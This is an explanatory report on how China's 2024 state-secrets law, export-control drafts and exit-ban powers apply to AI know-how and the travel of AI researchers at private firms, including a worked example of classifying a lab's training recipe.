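# China's state-secrets law and travel controls on AI researchers

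## What AI know-how is and how it leaves a country

China uses laws on state secrets, technology exports, data, foreign investment and border crossings to limit how advanced knowledge of artificial intelligence (AI) can leave the country. Beijing wrote these laws at different times and mostly for other purposes. It also uses less formal controls. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that officials require some leading AI staff at private companies, and in some cases their spouses and children, to get permission before they travel abroad. The laws are public, but the evidence for the travel approvals comes from press reports and is therefore weaker.

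All these controls target know-how, meaning whatever a team needs to build an AI system and make it work. Some of it is in files and some is in people's heads. Files and people leave a country in very different ways, so a rule that works well on one can be useless on the other.

### The forms of know-how

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, starts as a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developer feeds it a huge amount of text in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the program predicts the text a little better. In a second phase, people and other programs grade the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Every stage produces something a competitor could use.

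Research ideas are the easiest of these to carry, because they can be explained in a paragraph or a short conversation. An idea might be, for example, a network design that uses only a fraction of the network on any given word, which saves a great deal of computing. A training recipe makes the idea specific by setting out which data to use, in what proportions and order, which settings to use in each phase, and what to change when a run goes wrong. Code is the software that carries out the recipe on thousands of chips at once, which is difficult because at that scale some chip is always failing. Data includes raw text, much of which anybody can collect from the web, and far smaller sets of worked problems and graded answers that firms pay specialists to write.

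Recipes and code can be copied in seconds. Weights take longer, but not by enough to matter. The commentator scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest model with openly published weights at the time. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and transfers in under forty minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

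Someone who has a model's weights can run and adapt the model, but cannot work out from the weights alone how to make the next one. Doing that requires the training recipe, the data, the code, and know-how that is not recorded in any of these files.

This last ingredient is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Suppose the model's error jumps three weeks into a training run. The engineer on duty can wait, go back to a saved copy, throw out the latest data or change the settings, and a wrong choice wastes days of work by thousands of expensive chips. Somebody who has been through twenty such runs tends to choose well but often cannot fully explain why. A new laboratory gets this skill by hiring people who have it or by making the mistakes itself. Teams gradually write more of it down, so part of what was tacit last year is in a manual this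 year. But the newest part is still in people's heads, and it spreads only when those people move or work closely with somebody else.

Know-how also loses value over time, and model weights lose it fastest. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of model capability, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. At that pace, a thief who stole a leading closed model would have about four months before anybody could download an equally good one for free. The pace of the field suggests that an engineer who moves to another country stays useful for much longer, which would partly explain why a government would worry about people when files are so much easier to copy.

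### Seven ways out

Know-how leaves a country by seven main routes.

1. Emigration and poaching. A researcher moves abroad, or a foreign company hires them away. No other route carries so much tacit knowledge, and the new employer goes on benefiting for years.

2. Talk on trips. At a conference, an investor meeting or a dinner with old classmates, a visitor mentions what worked. Just as usefully, they mention what did not, which papers tend to leave out. The volume is small and nobody can log it.

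3. Papers. A firm publishes its ideas and part of its recipe, on purpose, and cannot take them back.

4. Open weights. A firm posts the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. The model goes out whole. The data usually stays behind, and the recipe goes out only as far as an accompanying paper describes it.

5. Sale of a company. The buyer gets code, data, weights and staff in one transaction, so this route can carry every form of know-how at once. The case that alarmed Beijing was Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese founders, which the American company Meta bought for $2 billion. China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase in April 2026, as Reuters recounted in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). A start-up can get a similar result by moving its own headquarters abroad. Reuters' unnamed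 sources said that China had opened investigations into Manus and other firms that did so.

6. Foreign access to a model. A customer abroad sends questions to a model running on the developer's servers, through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API, a channel for other software). The customer sees only answers. With enough answers, though, a rival can train an imitation, a technique that engineers call distillation. Chinese developers know the technique from the other side. An article from December 2026, 钛媒体's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), counts distillation among the methods by which they caught up so quickly.

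7. Spying. A hacker, a bribed insider or a thief with a laptop bag takes files without the owner's consent. Anything in a file is open to this route: weights, code, data, written recipes.

Chinese regulators appear to draw similar lines. In July 2026 the commerce ministry consulted leading firms about limiting the transfer of key training data overseas and the downloading of weights by foreign users, while letting foreign customers keep using the models as a service. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* relays this account from two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. In October the ministry publicly proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies that likewise exempted access through APIs, websites and apps, according to a Reuters story, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts anything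 already public through papers or open releases.

Export rules of this kind apply to companies and files, and they do little to stop a researcher from emigrating or talking too freely abroad. To prevent either by force, a state has to control researchers themselves.

### Private firms near the frontier

China has long limited foreign travel by key university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, as 吳 (2026) notes in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, a summary of the Bloomberg reports for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. The leading AI work, however, happens in private companies. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) makes the GLM series. DeepSeek became famous abroad with its R1 model in early 2025. Much of China's AI elite emerged only after ChatGPT appeared in late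 2022, mostly inside such companies, according to the Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

China also has dozens of AI companies, a changing group that *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts with three American frontier companies. Having so many firms is good for competition but makes secrecy harder, since each one adds people and servers to watch.

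These firms sell abroad, and many release their model weights for free. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each offer some closed models and some open ones. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread adoption of Chinese open-weight models around the world. So the companies deliberately let a good deal of Chinese know-how leave the country as part of how they win users, and any control has to either allow for this or stop it.

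In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and the gap seems to have grown during the autumn. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In the summer of 2026 it looked as if the gap might close. In results that Moonshot published for 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, by scaling01's count. However, a company chooses which results to publish, and later reports were less favourable. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* ("China's open AI models may be weaker than estimated", 2026) covered new results from the testing company Artificial Analysis that put Chinese open-weight models behind their American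 rivals. By 27 November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and attributed it to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, among other things.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, gives a more favorable figure, putting the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This need not contradict the other estimates, because a small gap in score can correspond to a long gap in time. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scores 144.6 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released ten days later, scores 152.0, about 5 percent higher. But OpenAI's o3 had already passed 144.6 in April, seven and a half months before DeepSeek-V3.2. The percentage also means little because the zero point of such an index is arbitrary. For secrecy,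 the gap in time is the better measure because it approximates how long a rival would need to reach the same level unaided.

China guards its AI know-how closely, which is a little odd for a country that is behind. When it restricted exports of battery-making technology in July 2025, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, interpreted the step as a sign of confidence that China led the world in that field. That explanation does not fit AI, but a country that is behind overall can still be ahead in particular areas, which is likely one reason for guarding its know-how. Chinese firms are short of advanced chips, and BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from a Bank of Finland research institute, credits them with innovating in response. Methods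 that get more out of less computing would also be useful to companies in California. The commerce ministry's stated reasons include misuse, such as AI systems that write and modify malicious software on their own.

### Coercive secrecy

Coercive secrecy uses legal compulsion and control of people to keep knowledge from leaving, whether or not those people agree. Most secrecy in AI is milder. An engineer at an American laboratory, for example, signs a confidentiality agreement and keeps the training recipe secret. A court may enforce the agreement, but the engineer chose to sign it and can resign and move to Paris, while still having to keep certain subjects confidential. Somebody who needs official permission for each trip abroad cannot freely make that move.

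Some cases fall between consent and compulsion. A person who takes a post with access to state secrets normally knows that it comes with restrictions, including a cooling-off period after leaving, when new jobs and foreign travel stay restricted. They agree to these restrictions when they take the post and are compelled to follow them afterwards. China's state-secrets law, as revised in 2024, works largely through such posts. The reported travel approvals go further, since they apply to people who joined private companies and to relatives who may know nothing about the work.

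The US government also uses compulsion. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, The Straits Times reported. The order restricted access to the models but not travel by the people who built them.

Apart from any question of rights, an engineer's consent to secrecy matters in practice because often only the engineer knows which parts of their knowledge are worth protecting. An engineer who accepts the need for secrecy will use that judgement to protect them, and a border official cannot make that judgement instead.

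### Main measures, 2020 to late 2026

- August 2020: The commerce and science ministries add AI technologies, among them personalised recommendation, to the list of restricted exports.
- December 2020: The Export Control Law takes effect.
- September 2021: The Data Security Law takes effect.
- September 2022: Security assessments become compulsory for certain transfers of data abroad.
- July 2023: A revised Counter-Espionage Law takes effect.
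- December 2023: The ministries publish a revised export catalogue.
- May 2024: The revised state-secrets law takes effect.
- September 2024: New implementing regulations for the state-secrets law take effect.
- October 2024: The government issues new export control regulations, as Geopolitechs (2024) reported in *China's New Export Control Regulations*.
- July 2025: The ministries add battery-making technologies to the export catalogue.
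- April 2026: The state planning agency orders Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus.
- May 2026: Bloomberg reports advance travel approval for top AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to 吳.
- June 2026: The authorities issue rules that tighten control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.
- July 2026: Reuters reports, from unnamed sources, talks on limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.
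- 15 September 2026: Order No. 841, the State Council's regulation on exit and entry, takes effect, with exit bans for some technology-export violations, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).
- 28 September 2026: Bloomberg reports, from unnamed sources, that travel approval now extends to some executives' families.
- 16 October 2026: The ministries propose adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI, with comments due by 15 November; a duty to register certain transfers starts the same day.
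- 22 October 2026: An account with ties to state television announces that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

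## What the 2024 state-secrets law covers

China's national legislature passed its basic secrecy law, the Law on Guarding State Secrets, in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and February 2024. The latest revision took effect on 1 May 2024. On paper, the law protects only information that someone with the authority to do so has classified, so an AI company can have extremely valuable know-how that is not a state secret. How much the law affects such a company depends on who can classify information, what they can classify and what happens once they do.

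### How information becomes a state secret

The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2024) defines state secrets in Article 2 of its English version as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests". They must be identified through a legal procedure, and for a set time only a limited number of people may know them. The translator added "vital". The Chinese text, which NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* shows beside the 2010 version, requires only that a matter bear on national security and interests, which is a much lower bar.

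Article 13 lists seven categories in which secrets can arise: major policy decisions, defence, diplomacy, the economy, science and technology, security and criminal investigations, and anything else the national secrecy administration adds. Officials must classify a matter that falls within one of these categories if leaking it could harm the country's security and interests in politics, the economy, defence, foreign affairs or a similar field. A technology with no military use can therefore qualify because of the economic harm a leak could cause.

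These categories are too broad to apply directly, so officials use catalogues. The secrecy administration draws them up, alone or with the ministry in charge of the field. Under the administration's 2025 rules on classification (国家秘密定密管理规定), each entry lists an item, its secrecy level, its maximum secrecy period, who may know it and which tier of government should produce it. Officials need to publish a catalogue only "within the relevant scope", and they classify the catalogue itself if its contents are secret. An engineer at a private firm may be unable to find out whether any AI technique is listed.

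Article 14 sets three levels of secrecy based on the expected harm from a leak. Information is top secret if a leak would do extremely serious damage, secret if it would do serious damage, and confidential if it would do damage.

Central and provincial bodies can classify information at all three levels, and bodies at the level of a large city can classify at the lower two. All of these bodies can authorise other organisations to classify. Inside an authorised organisation, the person handling the matter proposes a level, a time limit and a list of people who may know the information. A classification officer, by default the head of the organisation, approves the proposal, and both record their grounds in writing.

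An organisation that works from an existing state secret must apply the same classification to what it produces, even if it has no authority to classify information itself. The State Council's 2024 regulation implementing the law applies this rule to summaries, compilations and more detailed versions. For example, a contractor's two-page summary of a secret ministry plan is also a state secret.

Article 20 sets default maximum terms of 30 years for top-secret matters, 20 for secret and 10 for confidential. Officials are supposed to choose a shorter term where they can, and the classification ends when the term expires unless they extend it beforehand. Even ten years is a very long time for AI know-how, which loses value quickly.

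Catalogues cannot keep up with AI research, but the implementing regulation has a procedure for matters they don't list. If such a matter meets the law's test, the organisation holding it proposes a classification, starts protecting it and reports it within ten working days. The national or provincial secrecy administration, depending on the case, then has ten working days to decide. A new training method could therefore become a state secret in about four weeks without anyone amending a catalogue.

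Article 35 requires a secrecy review before information goes public, and the implementing regulation makes this an item-by-item check. Article 36 covers data that are harmless separately but sensitive when combined. For example, the power consumption of one data centre reveals little, but the figures for every data centre in the country would show roughly how much computing power China has. Under the 2025 classification rules, if an organisation's combined data reach "a certain precision or scale" and it finds no catalogue entry for them, it must protect them and ask the ministry in charge. The rules give no figure for either, so a company with a large dataset would have to guess whether this requirement applies.

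Article 34 requires network operators, including large private internet companies, to manage what their users post. When they find a suspected leak, they must stop transmitting it, keep the records and report it. They must also delete material when the authorities tell them to. The implementing regulation also requires a complaints system and an emergency plan for leaks.

### What changed in 2024

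Much of the law is older than the current AI boom. The definition of a state secret is word for word the one from 2010, and the seven categories, three levels and maximum secrecy periods are also unchanged. Every organisation and citizen already had a duty to keep state secrets. People in posts with access to secrets already needed approval to go abroad, although *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, a client alert from the American law firm WilmerHale, presents that rule as new. Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* points out that inspectors' powers to read files, question staff and hold equipment look new in the statute but come from a 2014 regulation.

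The main differences are these:

| Subject | 2010 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | No mention of Party leadership | Party leads secrecy work; a central leading body sets strategy and major policy (Art. 3) |
| Power to classify | State bodies down to large-city level, and organisations they authorise | Also organisations that the national or a provincial secrecy administration authorises in special circumstances (Art. 17) |
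| Catalogues | Officials adjust them as circumstances change | Officials must also show that entries are necessary and reasonable (Art. 15) |
| Review of existing secrets | "Regular" | Every year (Art. 24) |
| Publication | Follow secrecy rules | Review before release (Art. 35) |
| Combined data | No provision | Extra protection where the combination is a state secret (Art. 36) |
| Network operators | Stop, record, report and delete leaks | Also manage users' posts and treat affected equipment (Art. 34) |
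| Work secrets | No provision | Protection under separate measures (Art. 64) |

The law's language on Party leadership probably changes little for a company, though it has drawn much of the attention. Article 3 puts the central Party body in charge of strategy, policy and coordination, while Article 15 leaves the catalogues to the secrecy administration. WilmerHale, however, says the Party body decides what counts as a state secret. The Party can influence the administration's choices, but it could also do so before 2024.

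The change in the power to classify secrets matters more for AI than it first appears. The interim classification rules of 2014 already let agencies delegate this power to organisations doing secret research for them. The change also lets a secrecy administration grant it directly. WilmerHale and a Morrison Foerster alert, *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, both give urgency as an example of when this might happen. Article 17 does not mention urgency, but refers to special circumstances in which the normal route does not work. Under the 2025 classification rules, these arise when an applicant has no superior body or no obvious ministry, when its secrets span several industries, or when the administration simply sees a need. A private AI company has no superior body, so it fits the first case well.

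Some of the other changes discourage officials from keeping too much secret. An annual review should lead to earlier declassification, and people can now be disciplined for skipping a declassification review if serious consequences follow. Article 19 encourages officials to mark the sensitive passages in a document so that they don't have to treat all of it as secret. The 2025 rules also direct them to classify as little and as precisely as possible. But officials also face discipline for failing to classify something important, so these restraints may be weaker in practice than they look.

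The implementing regulation has 74 articles and took effect on 1 September 2024, according to Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). One practical addition, highlighted in China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024), is that every body with classifying power must keep its own list of secret matters up to date. The classification rules followed on 1 May 2025. The State Council's official gazette (2026) for 20 June listed a further decree, the Provisions on the Identification of State Secrets. Its English title could refer to either classification or the expert rulings that investigators request in leak cases, so the decree may have changed some of the details given here.

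### Work secrets

The 2024 revision brought "work secrets" into the state-secrets law for the first time. A work secret is information that is not a state secret but that a public body must protect because leaking it would do some harm. Geotechnopolit compares the category to America's "controlled unclassified information" and notes that government staff have had to protect work secrets since the Civil Servant Law of 2005.

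The legislature made the wording on work secrets vaguer before passing the law. The October 2023 draft covered matters whose leak would hinder an organisation's normal work or adversely affect national security or the public interest. Article 64 of the final law refers only to "certain adverse effects", without specifying on what. It leaves the details to separate management measures, and the government does not appear to have published any that apply nationally. For now the main rule is Article 73 of the implementing regulation. Under it, central ministries define the work secrets in their fields and file the list with the secrecy administration, and officials responsible for a serious leak face discipline.

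WilmerHale worries that the work-secret category could include information that companies gather through ordinary research and due diligence. That concern is reasonable for a consultant who obtains a ministry's unpublished plans, but less so for an AI lab's own work, because Article 64 covers what "organs and units" produce or obtain while performing their functions. If a lab describes its training methods in a filing to a ministry, the ministry may have to treat its copy as a work secret, but the lab's original does not become one as a result.

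### Penalties for leaks

China's secrecy administration defines a leak broadly. Under its rules on leak cases (泄密案件查处办法), in force since 2018, a person leaks a secret by letting an unauthorized person learn it, or by letting it go beyond the permitted group without being able to prove that no outsider learned it. A missing top-secret document counts as leaked after ten days, and a missing document at a lower classification level after 60. A secret on an internet-connected computer also counts as leaked if somebody else takes control of the computer remotely, even if no one can show that the intruder read the file.

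The milder consequences are administrative. Article 57 provides for workplace discipline and the confiscation of illegal gains for acts such as copying a secret illegally, sending it abroad or mentioning it in private conversation. In serious cases, a network operator that does not deal with a leak or cooperate with investigators faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), which is trivial for a company the size of Alibaba. The managers responsible face smaller fines.

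Article 62 of the state-secrets law refers to the Criminal Law, which sets the prison terms. Article 398 of the Criminal Law provides up to three years for an official who leaks state secrets in serious circumstances, deliberately or through negligence, and three to seven years in especially serious ones. Courts can punish people who are not officials on the same scale. Under Article 111, anyone who steals, buys or illegally provides state secrets for a foreign organisation or person normally faces five to ten years. The worst cases can bring life imprisonment or, under Article 113, death.

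Article 111 also covers "intelligence", which weakens the rule that only classified information is protected. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court defined the term as matters that bear on national security and interests and are not yet public, or that should not be public under the relevant rules. After a suspect has passed information on, prosecutors can ask the secrecy administration to rule on whether it was a state secret or intelligence. An engineer who describes unpublished methods to a foreign company could in principle face this charge even if nobody had classified those methods. It is unclear how readily prosecutors would apply the charge to commercial AI work, but the possibility alone may make people cautious.

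### Whom the law binds

Foreign lawyers and commentators disagree about whether these rules burden business in general or mostly concern officials. WilmerHale reads Article 8 as requiring every organisation to set up a secrecy office or appoint a secrecy officer, regardless of who owns the organisation and whether it is likely to handle secrets. It reads Article 24 as requiring every organisation to review its secrets annually. Geotechnopolit argues that the revision is about government staff and that foreign observers have exaggerated the danger to companies. Dang's news report, *China rolls out strict new measures for government sector*, likewise presented the implementing regulation as rules for officials.

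Articles 8 and 24 place their duties on "organs and units" (机关、单位), which Article 7 defines, for the rest of the law, as state organs and units involved in state secrets. The phrase sounds general and is easy to translate as "organisations", but a games studio with no access to secrets is neither a state organ nor a unit involved in state secrets, so it does not need a secrecy officer. WilmerHale's reading of the two articles is therefore wrong. The definition was also in the 2010 law, and Henan province's secrecy measures, in force since February 2026, repeat it.

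The narrow reading is flawed in a different way, because "units involved in state secrets" need not belong to the government. Article 7 does not mention ownership. Geotechnopolit refers to people with access to secrets as government staff, but Article 43 covers anyone in a secrecy-related post. The implementing regulation also sets conditions for companies that do secret work, such as a clean criminal record and, normally, Chinese citizenship for the staff involved. The law plainly covers a private firm that builds a secret computer system for the army.

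Article 5 of the law obliges all organisations and citizens to keep state secrets, and Article 28 bars any organisation or individual from illegally obtaining documents that contain them. In *“4·15”全民国家安全教育日*, an article for National Security Education Day, 任 (2026) criticises people who think secrecy concerns only officials and staff with clearance, and argues that there are no "outsiders" to it. That fairly describes Article 5, though the duty does not require everyone to run a secrecy office.

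Morrison Foerster's reading is the closest to the text of the law. It says the revision mainly affects state agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets, with some risk for other companies that deal with them. But an AI company can join the first group without seeking a government contract if officials decide that something it developed is a state secret. WilmerHale is therefore right to worry about uncertainty, even though it misreads who has to appoint a secrecy officer.

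### Could officials classify a private lab's training recipe?

Suppose a private lab in Hangzhou finds a training recipe that halves the computing needed for a leading model, and keeps it to itself. The detailed rules for such a case are in the 2015 regulations on science and technology secrets (科学技术保密规定), issued by the science ministry and the secrecy administration. They predate the 2024 law but are specific enough to show how the process would work.

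The recipe would meet the main test for classification fairly easily. Officials must classify a scientific or technical matter that bears on national security and interests if its leak could weaken defence or public security, reduce the country's competitiveness in science and technology, hold back long-term development, or damage China's reputation and foreign relations. A method that gets twice as much work out of scarce chips clearly affects competitiveness. The rules also list "key technical know-how, parameters and processes" among the core points that a classification can protect.

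They also bar officials from classifying anything already public in China or abroad, or anything whose spread officials cannot effectively control. If the lab had already described its recipe in a paper, officials could not classify it. If thirty engineers knew the recipe and five had since joined competitors, the lab could argue that control was no longer realistic.

A stronger objection is that the 2025 classification rules forbid officials to classify trade secrets as state secrets, and an unpublished recipe looks like a typical trade secret. Under new rules from the market regulator, trade secrets cover commercial information that has value, is not publicly known and is subject to the owner's confidentiality measures, according to Morgan Lewis' *With New Regulations China Modernizes the Administrative Regime to Protect Trade Secrets* (2026). Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on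 technology leaks with updated secrecy laws* reports that the rules took effect on 1 June 2026 and expressly include data, algorithms and code.

Read literally, the ban would settle the matter in the lab's favour, but it may not in practice. Nearly every technology that gives a company an international edge is also a trade secret, so a complete ban would leave officials little of the competitiveness test to apply to companies. Article 13 of the law also outranks an administrative rule, and it directs officials to classify matters that meet its conditions. The ban probably protects customer lists and sales plans, but it seems less likely to stop a ministry from classifying the recipe once it has decided the recipe is strategically important.

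The lab could not classify the recipe itself unless it had been granted that power. Under the 2015 rules, an organisation without the power first protects the matter and then applies to a superior body. If it has no superior, it applies to the ministry or department in charge of its industry, and failing that to the science department of its province. For the Hangzhou lab, this would probably mean a department in Zhejiang province or a ministry in Beijing. The lab could apply for the power to classify its own work if it regularly produced secrets, which the 2025 rules define as an average of at least six a year over three years. The power normally lasts up to five years, and the lab could not pass it on.

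The rules seem to depend on the lab coming forward, which it would have little commercial reason to do. It is less clear whether officials could impose a classification on an unwilling company. A ministry can directly correct a classification decision by an organ or unit below it, but "organ or unit" again means a state organ or a unit involved in state secrets, and a lab with no secrets yet is arguably neither. State funding would make it easier to impose a classification, since under the 2015 rules officials consider classification when they approve a project, evaluate its results and accept the finished work. A lab that accepted a secret government project would have agreed to the secrecy regime before it developed a recipe to protect.

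The level would probably be confidential or secret, since the 2015 rules reserve top secret for technology whose leak would do exceptionally serious harm. Either way, the lab's work would change a great deal:

- It would have to name the people who may know the recipe and treat them as secrecy-involved personnel, with the limits on travel and later employment that come with such posts.
- It could not keep the recipe on ordinary computers or send it over the internet without approved protection. A computing cluster that processed it would need official testing and approval before use.
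- Staff would need a secrecy review before publishing a paper or speaking at a conference, and could not include the secret itself. An ordinary patent would require declassification first.
- If the recipe came from a secret project, the lab could not normally employ people from abroad on it.
- It would need approval from the original classifying body to license the recipe to another Chinese company, and from a higher authority to take it abroad or use it in a venture with foreign investors.

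Computing would probably be the largest expense, because secrecy rules are meant to limit network connections and the number of people with access, and a large training run needs many of both. The law provides compensation for individuals whose rights are restricted by secrecy, but neither the law nor its implementing regulation provides compensation for a company that can no longer sell or publish its own invention.

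There is no well-known case of Chinese authorities classifying a private company's AI work. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, since the classification could be secret and the company probably could not announce it. But if officials had classified much of the leading labs' work, those labs would probably publish far less than they do.

Classification works less well for tacit knowledge. The 2015 rules require officials to give each secret a name and identify its core points. They can do this for a data mixture or a set of training parameters, but hardly for an engineer's judgement. The ban on discussing state secrets in private conversation covers spoken know-how only if it falls within those points.

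## The legal powers to stop a person leaving

Officials can keep an engineer's judgement in China only by keeping the engineer there. Chinese law gives them two kinds of power to do this, exit approval and exit bans, which news reports often conflate.

Exit approval requires everybody in a certain kind of post to get permission before each trip abroad, even if nobody suspects them of anything. An exit ban applies only to a citizen named in a decision. The authority that issues the decision sends it to the immigration authorities, who then stop that person at the border. Until then, the person can leave freely.

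Song and Guan (2026) stress the difference between employers' travel restrictions and formal exit bans in a guide for the Chinese law firm Han Kun to the exit rules that took effect in September. An official who travels without the employer's approval, or keeps a passport that the employer is supposed to hold, has generally broken an internal rule. Border officers enforce a ban only if a competent authority has formally imposed one and told them about it. An employer's approval does not prevent another authority from imposing a ban. The difference matters less in practice, because a person whose employer holds their passport cannot travel abroad even without a ban.

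The main powers are these:

| Power | Who decides | Test | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit approval (state-secrets law, Art. 45) | The body in charge of the person's appointment or foreign travel, after the employer's opinion | Must refuse if the trip would endanger national security or seriously damage national interests | Every trip while in the post |
| Cooling-off period (state-secrets law, Art. 46) | Employer sets the length | Person has left a post with access to state secrets | About six months to three years |
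| National-security exit ban (2012 exit law, Art. 12) | Departments of the State Council | Person may endanger national security and interests | No limit stated |
| Technology exit ban (Order No. 841, Art. 4) | Commerce ministry and other State Council departments | Breach of export or technology-trade rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | No limit stated |
| Supply-chain exit restriction (April 2026 regulations, Art. 16) | Departments of the State Council | Failure to carry out China's countermeasures against foreigners | No limit stated |

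### Posts with access to state secrets

Article 43 of the state-secrets law covers secrecy-involved personnel (涉密人员), people whose posts give them access to state secrets. It ranks them as core, important or ordinary, and institutions tie these ranks to the three levels of secrecy. Nanchang Hangkong University's 2018 secrecy rules, for example, match core staff with top-secret material, important staff with secret material and ordinary staff with confidential material.

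Under the State Council's 2024 regulation implementing the law, the employer decides which posts involve secrets, and its personnel department vets candidates before they start and periodically afterwards. The police and state security authorities help if asked. Candidates must have good political character, complete secrecy training and sign a pledge. The Nanchang university's checks also cover education, career, main social ties and contacts with foreign organisations. It rejects anyone with permanent or long-term residence abroad, so a returning AI researcher with a US green card could not take such a post there.

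Graduate students can fall under similar rules. In 2016 the education ministry, the secrecy administration and the State Council's academic degrees committee issued measures for those who work directly on secret projects or handle many state secrets. These students normally see only material classified as confidential, and a supervisor has to apply if they need anything at the next level up.

A person in the post needs approval for every trip abroad. The employer's personnel department and secrecy office give an opinion, and the request then goes to the body with authority over the person's appointment or foreign travel. The traveller must take secrecy training beforehand and report relevant events while abroad. Article 45 lists grounds on which the approving body must refuse but none on which it must agree, so it seems free to refuse for lesser reasons. Neither the law nor the implementing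 regulation sets a deadline for a decision or provides for an appeal.

The 2024 revision kept the sentence on trip approval word for word, as NPC Observer's comparison shows, but added a restriction on people who have left their posts. The 2010 law already barred them from taking jobs in breach of the rules during their cooling-off period (脱密期), and Article 46 now also bars them from going abroad in breach of the rules. Trips that follow the rules are still lawful. Some institutions had already restricted former post-holders in this way. The Nanchang rules count them as secrecy-involved personnel until their cooling-off period ends, and require them to be managed according to their old rank.

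The law does not set the length of the period. 涉密型雇员流动的法律规制 ("Legal regulation of the mobility of employees with access to secrets"; Xie Decheng, 2021) gives the national secrecy administration's figures as two to three years for core personnel, one to two years for important personnel and six months for ordinary personnel. The employer picks the length within those ranges. Before the person leaves, the employer holds a reminder talk, takes back secret documents and equipment, cuts off access to secret systems and obtains a signed pledge. If the person isn't moving to another state body that can take over supervision, the employer asks the secrecy administration in the relevant city to supervise the person, together with the labour authorities and the police.

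Xie Decheng objects that this lets the employer decide a matter in which it has an interest. A company that wants to keep its staff has an incentive to choose the longest period and draw up a long list of forbidden jobs. It is also unclear how an employee could contest the decision. The restriction comes from public law, which suggests a suit against an authority, but the employer made the decision, which suggests a labour dispute.

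In a 2018 case, a private company hired an engineer away from a state rocket-engine institute in Xi'an, raising his pay from 120,000 yuan a year to a million. The institute announced that he was "important secrecy-involved personnel" with a two-year cooling-off period, and asked a labour arbitration commission to order him to return and serve it there. Xie Decheng thinks the institute misunderstood the law, which does not require people to spend the period with their old employer. Xie found the same misunderstanding at other military contractors.

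Another grievance was that people in a cooling-off period had no right to compensation. An employee who signs an ordinary non-compete agreement, which can last up to two years, is entitled to compensation, by default 30 percent of their previous average wage. The 2024 revision partly addresses this. Article 43 now provides for "corresponding treatment or compensation" for personnel whose rights suffer because of secrecy. The legislature added this provision after the October 2023 draft and left the amount to other state rules.

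Articles 43 to 46 restrict an AI researcher's travel only if the researcher holds or recently held a post involving state secrets. A private lab that holds no state secrets has no such posts, so the articles give nobody the power to approve its engineers' trips abroad. But an engineer who joins that lab from a missile institute could remain under travel limits for up to three years. The articles do not cover a researcher's spouse or children. Officials would therefore need another legal basis for much of the exit approval that the press has reported at private AI firms.

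### The national-security ground in the 2012 law

The National People's Congress' *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), in force since July 2013, applies to everybody, whatever their job. Most of Article 12 is routine and stops people from leaving if they have no valid travel document, are serving a sentence, are suspects in a criminal case, or have been told by a court to stay because of a pending civil case. Its fifth item is much broader and covers any citizen who may endanger national security and interests, if a competent department of the State Council decides that they cannot leave.

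To use this ground, a department need only predict that the person may do harm, even if the person has broken no rule, has no access to secrets and is not suspected of a crime. An official who feared that an engineer would take a training recipe to a foreign competitor could use it before the engineer had done anything wrong. Article 12 sets no maximum length for the ban and does not require the department to explain its decision.

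The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, gives the Ministry of State Security a similar power. Under Article 33, the ministry can keep a citizen in the country for "a certain period" if their departure might endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. State security bodies at provincial level and above can also have people suspected of spying stopped at the border.

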